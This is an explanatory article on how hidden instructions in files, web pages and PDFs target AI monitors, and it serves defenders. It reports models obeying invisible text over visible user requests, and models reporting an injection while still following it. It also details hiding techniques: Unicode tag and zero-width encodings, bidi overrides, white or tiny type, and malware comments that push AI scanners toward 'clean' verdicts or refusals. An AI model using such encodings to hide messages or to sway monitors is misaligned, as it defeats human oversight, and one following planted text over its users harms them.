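# Hidden Instructions in the Files, Encodings and Images That AI Monitors Read

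## What is a hidden instruction to an AI monitor?

A hidden instruction to an AI monitor is text that someone plants in a file, web page or message where an automated checker will read it but a person probably will not see it. The monitor is an AI model that reads a piece of content, or the actions of another AI system, and decides whether to allow, flag or block it. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a simple case in December 2025. A web page advertising "military glasses" showed visitors a picture of sunglasses, a fake special discount and fake customer comments. An AI system vetting the page for an advertising platform would also have read a passage, invisible in the browser, that was written to look like new instructions from the system's operator. According to this passage, a compliance team had already validated the advertisement and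 the reviewer should approve it.

The scammer had put 24 such attempts on the page, hiding them by different methods and labelling some of the methods in the source code. Repetition makes sense because only one copy has to survive whatever cleaning the page goes through. Unit 42 believed this was the first reported real-world attempt to get past an AI ad reviewer in this way. The page is good evidence that people try this, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case where such an attempt had worked on a deployed system.

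### The four roles

The author of the planted text is whoever wrote the instruction and put it in place, in this case the scammer. The monitor is the AI ad reviewer. A human auditor is a person who checks the same material, usually as it appears on a screen. At an advertising platform, this might be an employee who looks at the page after a complaint. The thing under inspection is a piece of content here, but it can also be an agent, meaning an AI system that runs commands, edits files and fetches pages on somebody's behalf.

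The scammer wrote both the advertisement and the text hidden in it. With agents, the hidden text can come from someone else. An agent doing honest work may fetch a web page that a stranger has tampered with, and the page's text then enters the transcript, the record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned. If the monitor reads that transcript, the agent has passed it an instruction that the stranger wrote. An agent trying to get something past its monitor could also write the instruction itself.

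### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Security researchers use the term prompt injection for the general technique of putting text in a model's input to override or distort what the model's operator asked it to do. An attacker can do this directly, by typing the text to the model, or indirectly, by leaving it in material that the model will process later. The indirect form doesn't require access to the model.

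Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built small chat applications on OpenAI's models, with mock tools for searching, reading web pages and handling email. They also tested Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page a user had open in Microsoft's browser. In the Bing tests, they steered the chatbot with instructions in HTML comments, which a browser does not display. Prompts that Bing would normally have filtered out in its chat window also got through when they were part of a page. Most of the demonstrations targeted assistants, but Greshake and colleagues also listed spam detection and other automated defences as possible targets.

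Hidden instructions are a greater risk for a monitor than for an assistant. An assistant can do much of its work without opening strangers' files, but a monitor's job is to read material from parties its operator does not trust. The attacker also needs less from a monitor, which only has to return the wrong verdict. A hijacked assistant has to carry out some action, such as finding a password file and uploading it, and each step can fail.

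### Why models have no firm boundary between data and instructions

A monitor's operator wants it to treat everything in the file as evidence, but nothing in the design of current language models guarantees that it will. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the difficulty by comparing it with an older problem, SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. For years attackers typed fragments of SQL into web forms, and careless websites ran the fragments as commands. The solution was the parameterised query, in which the programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the visitor's input separately, so that the database engine can never execute the input.

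A language model has no separate slots for instructions and data. Suppose a recruiter uses a model to score a CV. The request and the CV go in as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from everything that came before. If the candidate has added a line in white text asking for an interview, that line is part of the sequence just as the recruiter's request is. Fetterman (2026) points out in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* that malware scanning has the same structure, since the model receives the analyst's question together with the contents of the suspicious file.

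Model developers wrap each part of the input in role tags that label its source, such as the operator, the user or a tool. They also train models to rank these sources, so that a model can use information from a tool's output but should not follow instructions in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these tags determine which source a model internally assigns to a text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the tag around a passage from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the probes could learn only the tag's effect on the activations.

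Then they gave the probes real user messages inside tool tags, which is roughly what happens when someone hides a command in a web page. Across four models, the probes rated the messages 76–88% user text and never more than 20% tool output, so how a passage sounded affected the ratings more than its tag did.

This internal confusion was also correlated with successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues kept the malicious command fixed and varied only the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probes scored the command as least like user text, and 70% of the time when they scored it as most like user text.

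Models do resist many injections. In a separate test in the same paper, a standard injection, with a fake user command hidden in a web page, made most models leak the file in 0–2% of attempts, and one small model in 26%. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to models recognising common attacks they saw in training, which is of little help against unfamiliar phrasing. A monitor can therefore score very well on a published set of attacks and still be unable to tell reliably who is speaking to it. The probes covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it remains open whether larger ones keep the roles apart better.

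David C doubts that prompt injection can be fully cured. He argues that training a model to prefer instructions over data, marking the data for it, and scanning for injection attempts all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He would rather have designers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component that is tricked into using its special privileges by someone who lacks them. He also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. This is sensible advice for an assistant that reads strangers' email, but a monitor cannot follow it fully. A monitor's one privilege is giving the verdict, and that verdict is useless if it carries no more weight than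 the word of the party being inspected.

### Three ways to hide the text

The Unicode standard gives every character a number, called a code point, but some characters have no visible shape. *Scary Agent Skills*, a 2026 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, shows how these characters can hide instructions in a "skill", a file of written instructions that gives an agent an extra ability. The post adds invisible characters to a real skill from OpenAI, and certain models, including Gemini, Claude and Grok, are prone to interpret them as instructions. An auditor could read every visible line of such a file and find nothing wrong.

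Other text consists of perfectly ordinary characters that the document stores and the screen does not show. The scam page relied mostly on this, with type of size zero, white letters on a white background and passages positioned far off the edge of the window. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gives a harmless demonstration. Howard's team made a PDF of an algebra quiz with a sixth problem that did not appear on the displayed page but was there for any software extracting the text, and asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, for complete worked answers. Both solved the sixth problem along with the rest. They had recognised that something about the document was peculiar, and solved it anyway. (Neither was acting as a monitor, and the hidden problem asked for nothing that a careful assistant would refuse.)

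The same gap has appeared in American courts. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden prompt injections in court filings and hid more after being caught. A year earlier, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned that an AI tool summarising a brief reads the whole text layer, while the judge sees only the page. One party could therefore guide the court's tool without the judge knowing.

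The least technical way to hide an instruction is to leave it in plain view somewhere nobody looks. Coding agents commonly take directions from a plain text file called AGENTS.md. Marc David (2026) recounts in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that in October 2026 the company Forever Security reported finding one of these files in a customer's Downloads folder, with directions to install a software package already known to be malicious. Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran but could not work out how the file had got there. Anyone who opened the file could have read it. The file targeted a working agent, not a monitor, but a monitor that reads code comments, logs or long tool outputs also takes in a lot of text that people could read but mostly never will.

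These categories overlap. A browser doesn't display an HTML comment, but anyone who opens the page's source can see it. Whether a channel counts as hidden therefore depends on the auditor's tools and habits as much as on the file, and so does the remedy. Auditors need software that lists code points to find invisible characters, and they have to compare what the software extracts with what the screen shows to find undisplayed text. To find the instructions in the planted AGENTS.md, someone only had to open the file.

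### What the text does to a monitor

The scammer with the military glasses wanted a false "safe" verdict, the effect most people think of first, and malware authors want it too. In one malware campaign, according to the security company ESET, researchers found a prompt telling any AI model that analysed the file to ignore the harmful code and report the package as clean. In tests by Cisco's security group Talos, which Fetterman describes, even the best techniques for interfering with AI analysis of malware steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in only about 35% of runs.

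An attacker can also try to keep the monitor from giving any verdict. Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, and a model may also decline when such a request appears in a file it is supposed to inspect. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes spyware that opens with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. A computer running the program skips comments, so the spyware still works, but an AI scanner may stop at the comment before it reaches the real code. At the end of August, Markovic's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) covered a similar trick, which ESET named GuardBreaker.

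An even cruder method is to flood the model with text. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. ESET mentions a software package whose main file repeated one cheerful phrase tens of thousands of times ahead of the malicious script, apparently to fill the window before the model reached anything important.

Long sessions may make a monitor less accurate well before they fill its context window. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports tests of seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. In one test condition, two monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. The average across all seven declined smoothly, which hid the difference between monitors. The extra turns were routine agent work, not text planted to distract, so the result shows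 that length alone can hurt some monitors. It doesn't show how much worse a determined attacker could make the problem.

The harm caused by a refusal or overload depends on the software around the monitor. That software expects an answer such as "allow" or "block", so its developers have to decide in advance what happens if the monitor refuses, times out or returns a garbled reply. If the software lets the item through, which engineers call failing open, an attacker only has to make the monitor fail to get the same result as a false "safe". If the software holds the item back (failing closed), the malware does not get through, but every harmless file that triggers a failure is also held, usually until a person can review it. ESET notes that attackers could exploit this delay by deliberately steering AI agents towards steps that need human review.

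ESET advises that a lack of output must trigger further checks, and that no single language model should have sole authority to declare code safe. The first rule works when output is missing, but overloading a monitor does not always stop it from producing output. If the pipeline cuts a long file short, the monitor may return a confident "safe" that is correct for the part it received. The record will then show an ordinary completed check unless the software also logs how much of the file the monitor read.

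## How can a model read characters that a person cannot see?

A language model can read invisible characters because its input never passes through a screen. Computers store text as code points, which are numbers usually written in hexadecimal (base 16) after the prefix U+. The capital letter R, for example, is U+0052. Software draws the text on a screen for a person but passes it to the model separately, so a character that isn't visible on the screen can still reach the model intact.

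### From code point to screen, and from code point to model

To save or send text, software converts each code point into bytes, nearly always with a scheme called UTF-8. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) reports that 98.5% of websites used it in 2025. UTF-8's designers let the number of bytes per character vary because a fixed number would waste space, as Erziev (2025) explains in *À la recherche du sens perdu*. Plain English letters and punctuation take one byte each, and the highest code points take four.

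*Trojan Source*, by Boucher and Anderson, describes how software displays text. The software turns the bytes back into code points, looks up the characters, applies any control characters, and draws the shapes that the font provides. A character with no shape is invisible, and so is one that only controls how the software draws its neighbours.

Text reaches a language model without being drawn. A tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, whether or not the characters have a visible shape. Many tokenisers work directly on the UTF-8 bytes, so a character too rare to have its own vocabulary entry can still be encoded as several tokens. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, tested 130 invisible characters on ten tokenisers, including those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Nine recognised all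 130, and the tenth, from a small older model, ignored six. GPT-4o's tokeniser usually needed three or four tokens for one invisible character. It needed almost as many for an emoji, so a tokeniser handles an invisible character much like any other uncommon symbol.

### Four kinds of invisible character

Tag characters occupy the range U+E0000 to U+E007F, and most of them mirror ordinary keyboard characters one for one. Adding E0000 to a letter's code point gives its tag, so R becomes U+E0052. Microsoft (2026) explains that the block was meant for labelling the language of a passage, a use that is now largely obsolete. Tags are still used in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. The Welsh flag consists of a base flag, five invisible tags spelling "gbwls" and a closing tag. Because of these emojis, the first detector that Microsoft's researchers built for tag characters in email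 repeatedly flagged harmless messages.

Zero-width characters control how the visible characters around them fit together. The zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) keeps apart two letters that a font would otherwise merge (*What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, 2024). The zero-width joiner does the opposite, and Indic scripts and many compound emojis depend on it. A zero-width space (U+200B) marks a place where a line may break. None of these characters stands for a letter, so anyone hiding a message in them needs a code, such as one character for 0 and another for 1.

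Variation selectors choose between different forms of the character before them, and some emojis need one to display properly. There are 256 of them, one for each value a byte can take, so a single selector can represent any byte. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* credits this method to Paul Butler and shows that any two invisible characters are enough to encode arbitrary data. Its examples are the "invisible times" and "invisible plus" signs, which exist for mathematical notation. A detector that looks only for tag characters will miss both methods.

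Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so a line that mixes them with English needs rules for display order. Unicode has an algorithm for this, and direction control characters let a writer correct it when it gives the wrong result. If a right-to-left override (U+202E) comes before the letters abc, the screen shows cba while the stored order stays the same. All the letters remain visible, but a person reads them in a different order from the software.

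### Trojan Source

Boucher and Anderson used the direction controls to deceive people who review code. A compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run, processes characters in their stored order. Most compilers accept any character inside a comment or a quoted string, so Boucher and Anderson put the controls there and arranged the line so that it also looked like valid code in its displayed order.

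In the researchers' Python example, a function appears to subtract 50 from an account balance of 100. The word "return", which ends a function, appears on screen to be part of a comment. In the stored order it is outside the comment, so the function stops early and the balance stays at 100. The researchers built working examples in twelve languages. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trojan Source* (2021) announced the attack that November, after a 99-day embargo that gave the makers of compilers, editors and code repositories time to prepare defences. According to the announcement, the idea came from the researchers' earlier use of similar characters to break toxic-content filters and machine translation.

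An AI monitor that receives the source as text gets the characters in their stored order, as the compiler does. It may therefore notice what the human reviewer cannot, although Boucher and Anderson did not test language models in this work. The method is more worrying where a person has the final say. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies it to coding agents that ask their operator before running a command with administrator rights. The operator may see one command on the screen but approve a different one.

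### Twelve hidden characters, worked through

*Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, an October 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, provides a harmless file that shows how an auditor can find such text. In most browsers the file displays as a pair of square brackets with nothing between them. A short script that prints the name of every code point in the file lists fourteen. The first and last are the brackets, and the twelve in between have names such as "TAG LATIN CAPITAL LETTER L" and together spell "Language Log".

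The bytes give the text away too. A code point in this range takes four bytes, and UTF-8 fixes the first few binary digits of each byte, leaving 21 places for the code point itself. For the tag version of R, the conversion goes like this:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Code point | U+E0052 |
| The same number in 21 binary digits, grouped to fit | 011 100000 000001 010010 |
| Fixed digits that UTF-8 puts before each group | 11110, 10, 10, 10 |
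| The four bytes in binary | 11110011 10100000 10000001 10010010 |
| The four bytes in hexadecimal | F3 A0 81 92 |

All tag characters start with F3 A0 80 or F3 A0 81, so a long run of these bytes is easy to spot in a raw view of the file. A reader of Language Log listed the example's 51 bytes: one for each bracket, 48 for the twelve tag characters and one for the line break at the end.

The same message is much longer in a zero-width code. Each of its twelve characters becomes eight binary digits, which makes 96 invisible characters, or 288 bytes at three bytes each. The screen would still show only two brackets, but the text would contain 98 code points.

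An auditor can detect hidden characters by counting, but can't tell from the count whether they are hostile. A Welsh flag emoji uses seven code points to display one small picture, and a page of Persian or Hindi may contain many joiners and non-joiners. The auditor therefore needs the names and positions of the characters as well as the total. Trying more than one viewer also helps. Several of Language Log's readers saw gibberish between the brackets because their browsers had guessed the wrong encoding. The blog's author, Mark Liberman, commented that showing tag characters as gibberish would be safer than showing nothing, which is the official treatment.

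### Goodside's discovery and its follow-up

In January 2024 Riley Goodside showed that these characters could carry instructions to a chatbot. Goodside pasted ordinary-looking text into ChatGPT, and tag characters hidden in it made the chatbot call the image generator DALL-E. Within days, Johann Rehberger followed up with Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, which introduced a page that converts text into tag characters and back. Rehberger pointed out that models can write invisible text as well as read it. Rehberger also saw a problem for systems that rely on human approval, because a person may forward or approve a passage without knowing that it contains instructions.

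It is less clear why models can read the characters. Rehberger attributes this to their presence in the training data. Li and colleagues provide some indirect support. They rebuilt six published pipelines for cleaning training data and found that five removed none of their 130 invisible characters and the sixth removed seven. Erziev suggests that the way tokenisers handle bytes also contributes. The tag letters share their opening bytes, and the last byte increases by one with each letter of the alphabet. Many models can skip filler and solve simple substitution ciphers, so they might treat the text as another cipher, though Erziev calls this pure speculation.

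By 2026 criminals were using tag characters on a large scale to help phishing emails evade filters. While searching email for hidden prompt injections, Microsoft found finance-themed phishing messages whose senders had inserted a single invisible tag in the middle of words such as "funding". A recipient sees the whole word, while a filter may receive "fun", an unfamiliar token and "ding". Microsoft's detector flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day, and the high volume lasted about three months.

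The messages Microsoft sampled contained no hidden instructions, but invisible characters can also make a monitor miss a word that people can read. There is little sign that this tactic worked against Microsoft, which flagged over 99% of the campaign's messages by other means, such as the sender's reputation.

### The Reverse CAPTCHA study

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured how often models obey text of this kind. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid an instruction in each to give a particular wrong answer, using either tag characters or a zero-width code. Some prompts did not mention hidden text, some listed the code points with a statement that they encoded an instruction, and some included the complete decoding rules. In a further set of runs, Graves kept the complete rules but changed the hidden instruction to an openly hostile one to ignore everything the model had been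 told before.

Five models answered the questions with and without a tool for running Python code. They produced 8,308 outputs, including answers to control questions with nothing hidden in them. Graves counted a reply as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one.

| Model | Compliance without tools | Compliance with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
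| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool makes a large difference because it lets the model decode the characters with a few lines of code instead of having to recognize the pattern. When models with the tool complied, their replies typically contained a short program that subtracted E0000 from each tag character's code point, or converted the zero-width characters into binary digits and then into letters.

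These averages combine all the hint levels, and most of the runs included a hint. When the prompt gave no hint, compliance was at most 1.1% without tools and between 0 and 11% with them. Claude Opus 4 followed the tag text every time when it had both the tool and a hint. The high figures show that a model can decode hidden text and will often obey it after being told that an instruction is there, but not how often a model would find and obey the text without a hint. Graves makes the same distinction. The hints were in the system prompt, which an attacker who controls only a document can't access.

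Low compliance doesn't prove that a model failed to read the hidden text. A model that decoded the instruction but disregarded it and answered the question properly received the same grade as one that detected nothing. Some models do seem to disregard instructions they have decoded, because compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2 when the hidden text told them to ignore earlier instructions. With the same wording, compliance rose from 43.7% to 59.6% for Sonnet 4, so training against familiar attack phrases evidently did not have the same effect on every model.

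### Newer models, and models from different providers

The encoding mattered as much as the wording. With tools and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed the zero-width text in about 70% of runs and the tag text almost never, while Opus 4 followed the tag text more often than the zero-width text. Graves suspects that differences between the companies' tokenisers explain this. However, Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's tokenisers for GPT-4 and GPT-4o produce tokens for all 130 invisible characters they tried, but that ChatGPT's web page could repeat only 32 of them when they were pasted in. It seems more likely that OpenAI removes many of these characters before they reach the tokeniser. Rehberger reported in *Sneaky Bits* that a few vendors had made fixes of this kind.

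Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) reach the same conclusion about OpenAI in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*. To help teachers tell when a student had pasted an assignment into a chatbot, they used tag characters to hide an instruction to open with a reminder about honest work and end with a fixed code word. They tested each model on four assignments, three times each. By the end of July 2026, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the largest Qwen model had produced the code word in every trial, and OpenAI's latest GPT-5 models had never produced it. An older Qwen model received the characters but never followed the instruction. For Meta's Llama models, the characters were lost in tokenisation.

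This result contrasts sharply with Graves's because nobody had given these models a hint or told them to decode anything. The difference in tasks may matter. Graves asked models to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, while the classroom instruction only added two harmless lines to a reply that otherwise did the job. The classroom message was also longer, which may have made it easier to recognise as language. Nobody has separated the effects of task and length, and Aiersilan and colleagues' ratings draw on other people's published reports as well as their own trials. Still, hidden text may work without a hint more often than Graves's 0 to 11% suggests.

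Models sometimes followed the hidden text over a visible request. On 5 August, Aiersilan and colleagues visibly told three newer models to add no reminders and no closing line. Gemini 3.1 Pro added them anyway in all six trials and Grok 4.5 in five of six, while the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash left them out every time. In Grok's chat interface, the displayed reasoning included both the conflict and the decision to follow the invisible instruction.

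Claude Opus 5 behaved differently from the earlier Claude models. It read the hidden text, did not act on it, and opened its reply by warning the user that the message contained instructions in hidden characters. This is close to what an operator would want from a monitor, because a monitor that never receives the characters cannot report them, and one that silently follows them is worse. But this was one model tested through its chat product, and all these results can change with the next version.

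A monitor can miss a hidden instruction that the agent reads when the two come from different providers. Suppose the monitor's provider removes tag characters and the agent's provider does not. The monitor would correctly report that it found nothing wrong in its copy of the file, and the agent would then read the original, including the hidden instruction. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends testing whether the safety model and the working model treat invisible characters alike. It also recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned version to detect any removed characters.

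### What changes when the monitor can run code

Letting a monitor run code is useful because it can then unpack an archive or list the code points in a suspicious line. Graves's results also show a risk. A monitor that could not otherwise make sense of 96 zero-width characters can use code to translate them into plain English in one step, and the translation then enters its context as more text to read. None of the models in Graves's study was acting as a monitor, and a false trivia answer is a much smaller request than a false "safe" verdict. The study is evidence about how models read and obey hidden text in general, but it doesn't measure how often such text would change a monitor's verdict.

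Most attacks would lack the hint. Graves considers an attacker who can supply it by writing part of the prompt, for example through a tool description in a multi-agent system. But a careful operator might also supply it by telling the monitor to look for invisible characters and decode any it finds. Such a prompt makes the monitor's situation more like the runs in which compliance was high.

The wording around the request probably matters a lot. Graves's hints described the characters as an encoded instruction, whereas a monitor's prompt can describe them as evidence to report. In Aiersilan and colleagues' tests, models obeyed the hidden request in every trial, but when told to ignore any instructions in the pasted material or to treat it purely as data, each model obeyed in at most one trial. These results are encouraging but limited, because each combination had only about six trials and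 the hidden request was harmless.

Graves also suggests treating it as suspicious when a model writes code to decode Unicode characters. That makes sense for an assistant answering trivia questions, but a monitor's operator may have asked it to write such code. For a monitor, the useful warning sign is a verdict that changes after the decoding.

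## How can a document show a person one text and a model another?

A file usually stores its words separately from the instructions for displaying them. A person sees the words as displayed, but the software that prepares the file for a model tends to keep the words and discard most of the display instructions. A person therefore can't see a sentence in white letters on a white page, but the model receives it like any other sentence. Listing the code points won't reveal that the sentence is hidden, because its letters are ordinary characters.

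### What text extraction throws away

A PDF page is a list of drawing steps. Some set a font, size, colour or position, and others supply the characters to draw. A viewer follows the steps to paint the page. An extraction program reads the same list to collect the characters, together called the text layer. It may use the positions to work out the order of the words, but its output is plain text without colour, size or position. Hidden text also has legitimate uses. Scanned documents are often searchable because software has laid invisible text over the picture of each page.

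A web page's markup contains its words and structure, style rules set their appearance, and scripts can change either after the page loads. A browser combines all of this for a visitor, but a monitor may get the raw source, the text of the loaded page or a screenshot, depending on how its developers built it.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested which tools pass hidden text to a model by adding a sentence above a conference paper's title in black, in white and in tiny type. ChatGPT's web service, the extraction library PyMuPDF and Mistral's document reader each extracted all three versions from the PDF. When Mistral's reader received images of the pages instead, it missed the white and the tiny text. Google's Gemini service missed them too, apparently because it also read the pages as images. Two monitors can therefore receive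 different texts from the same file, and an operator can't know what text a model received without knowing how the file was read.

A document can show a person one text and a model another even when everything on the page is visible. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, altered the table in a font that matches each character with a shape. A person would see something like an ordinary copyright notice at the top of the paper, while extraction software would get an instruction to the reviewer. Selecting the passage with a mouse, which exposes white text, would not reveal the instruction, but pasting the text into another program would.

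### Four hiding places on a web page

In a longer report in March 2026, Unit 42 explained how the scammer behind the fake advertisement for military glasses hid the instructions. Besides using off-screen text and zero-size and white type, the scammer made some copies of the instructions transparent and used a style rule to stop the browser from displaying others.

The scammer also hid instructions in parts of the page that hold data for programs, including attributes (values attached to an element in the markup) and a section inside an image file that software treats as plain data. Finally, a script contained an encoded instruction, decoded it after a delay and inserted it invisibly into the page. A scanner misses the decoded text if it only inspects the downloaded file or finishes before the delay ends.

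Which of these copies reaches a monitor depends on what the monitor reads:

| Hiding place | Raw source | Text taken from the loaded page |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen styling | Present | Usually present |
| Off-screen position | Present | Present |
| Attributes and other metadata | Present | Usually absent |
| Text assembled by a script | Present in encoded form | Present once the script has run |

The scammer varied the wording as well. Some copies repeated the instruction in French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew, in case a filter blocked only the English. One split the instruction across several elements, none of which looked suspicious alone. Another imitated the punctuation of a structured data format to add a false field recording that the page had passed validation.

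This page was unusual. About three quarters of the pages with injections in Unit 42's data had only one, and the most common delivery method, at 37.8%, was plain visible text, often in a footer that few visitors read. Attributes accounted for just under a fifth. Many of the people who wrote the injections had no serious aim, and the largest group (28.6%) only wanted to make an AI tool produce irrelevant output. Attempts to get past content moderation were a small share, 9.5% according to the report's text and 5.5% according to its chart.

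The report describes the advertisement only as an attempted bypass, although one of its headings calls it a "bypass". Much better evidence about whether hidden text changes verdicts comes from academic publishing, where researchers have run controlled tests on thousands of AI-written reviews.

### The preprints of July 2025

Other researchers review a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. Many venues forbid reviewers to give the paper to a chatbot, but some reviewers do it anyway. A model that recommends accepting or rejecting a paper is acting as a monitor of a file written by the people whose work it is evaluating.

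Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (1 July 2025) reported hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers that authors post online before formal review. The instructions, in white or extremely small type, were one to three sentences long and were meant to make AI readers praise the paper, omit its weaknesses or recommend accepting it. Most of the papers were in computer science, and their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University.

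The idea was several months old by then. *Hey, Neurips and ICML*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, traces it to a social media post by Jonathan Lorraine in November 2024 and a paper by Rui Ye and others the following month. Both were meant to expose the weakness. Job applicants were already hiding similar text in their résumés, and Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, called the use in papers an obvious extension of that.

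Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases on 7 July and found 18 affected papers. Ten contained only a demand for a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained a full outline for the review, with four great strengths to praise and a few trivial, easily fixed weaknesses to mention. These outlines are the most troublesome for anyone checking a monitor's work, because a review with some mild criticism looks more honest than one with none.

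Many of the instructions were word-for-word copies, so Lin thinks authors passed them around. Lin found none on four other preprint sites or in published papers, but treats the 18 as a minimum. An author could hide the text in the version for reviewers and delete it before posting the paper publicly, so the known cases may mostly come from careless authors. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) points out that the preprint site arXiv lets anyone download the source files used to produce the PDFs. In those files, the hidden sentence is easy to read next to the commands that make it white and tiny.

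One author, an associate professor at KAIST, told Nikkei Asia that the text was inappropriate and that the paper would be withdrawn from the upcoming International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). KAIST said it had not known about the practice and would write guidelines. Another author, a professor at Waseda, defended the text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Later that month, *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review* (Gibney, 2025) reported in Nature that some of the studies would be withdrawn from preprint servers.

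Lee, a KAIST doctoral student, apologized in *Official Statements on the Recent Incidents Involving My Preprints* and took sole responsibility for hiding an instruction in one paper. Lee wrote that the co-authors had not known about it and that the ban on AI reviewing in no way excused the attempt.

### How far hidden text moves a verdict

An early test found no clear effect. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu and colleagues (2025) added one of the instructions from the preprints to two papers and had GPT-4o review them. The model still listed weaknesses. Its ratings were little help in judging the effect, because it had already given the papers high average scores, 8.3 and 8, without any hidden text.

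Keuper avoided this problem by testing an unfavourable instruction as well as a favourable one. Ten models reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The prompt told them that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Keuper counted any rating of borderline accept or better as an acceptance, and by that measure the original human reviewers had accepted 43%. These are the results for five of the models:

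| Model | No hidden instruction | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

The favourable instruction hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict, but the unfavourable one controlled it almost completely with a couple of sentences. Llama and two other models barely reacted to either instruction, but they also ignored the review form, and more than half of their reviews gave ratings that did not exist on it. Keuper speculates that models which follow instructions precisely are easier to manipulate. If so, the operator of a monitor has to choose between a model that is harder to manipulate and one that reliably answers in the fixed format the surrounding software needs.

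Keuper placed the instruction before text that software had already extracted, so the acceptance rates measure how a model responds to the instruction after receiving it. The separate test of PDF readers measures whether the instruction reaches the model.

Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, uploaded 180 medical manuscripts as Word files to four chatbots. Half of the manuscripts had already been published in journals. Each chatbot first gave its own recommendation. The researchers then hid a sentence asking for the opposite recommendation, in white type, between the abstract and the introduction. The chatbots changed their recommendation in 608 of 720 cases (84.4%). DeepSeek-V3 changed its recommendation every time, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 57.2% of cases.

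In a third round, the researchers told the chatbots to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript and report it. The overall rate fell only to 76.8%. DeepSeek detected the hidden sentence in 61.1% of the manuscripts but still changed its recommendation in 99.4%. Claude detected it in 98.8% and changed its recommendation in 38.9%. A model can evidently report an injection and follow it in the same reply, so an operator shouldn't treat the report as proof that the verdict is sound.

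Tomazini and colleagues conclude that the warning made no meaningful difference, but their total combines requests for rejection and requests for acceptance, which had different results. The chatbots had accepted most manuscripts at first, so 643 of the 720 hidden sentences asked for rejection. An attacker facing a monitor nearly always wants approval. Among the 77 sentences that asked for acceptance, the number that succeeded fell from 58 to 31 after the warning, or from about 75% to 40%. That is a considerable improvement, but still a poor result for a security check. The numbers are small, and each chatbot judged each version only once, so some manuscripts that a chatbot had rejected might have been accepted on a second reading with nothing hidden in them.

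Hidden text can also affect the reasons a model gives. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (JAMA Network Open, 2026), Choi, Jun and colleagues took one urology paper and made three more versions with deliberate flaws in the methods, results or discussion. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini reviewed the versions 30 times under each set of conditions, with and without a sentence in white type that praised the article and recommended acceptance.

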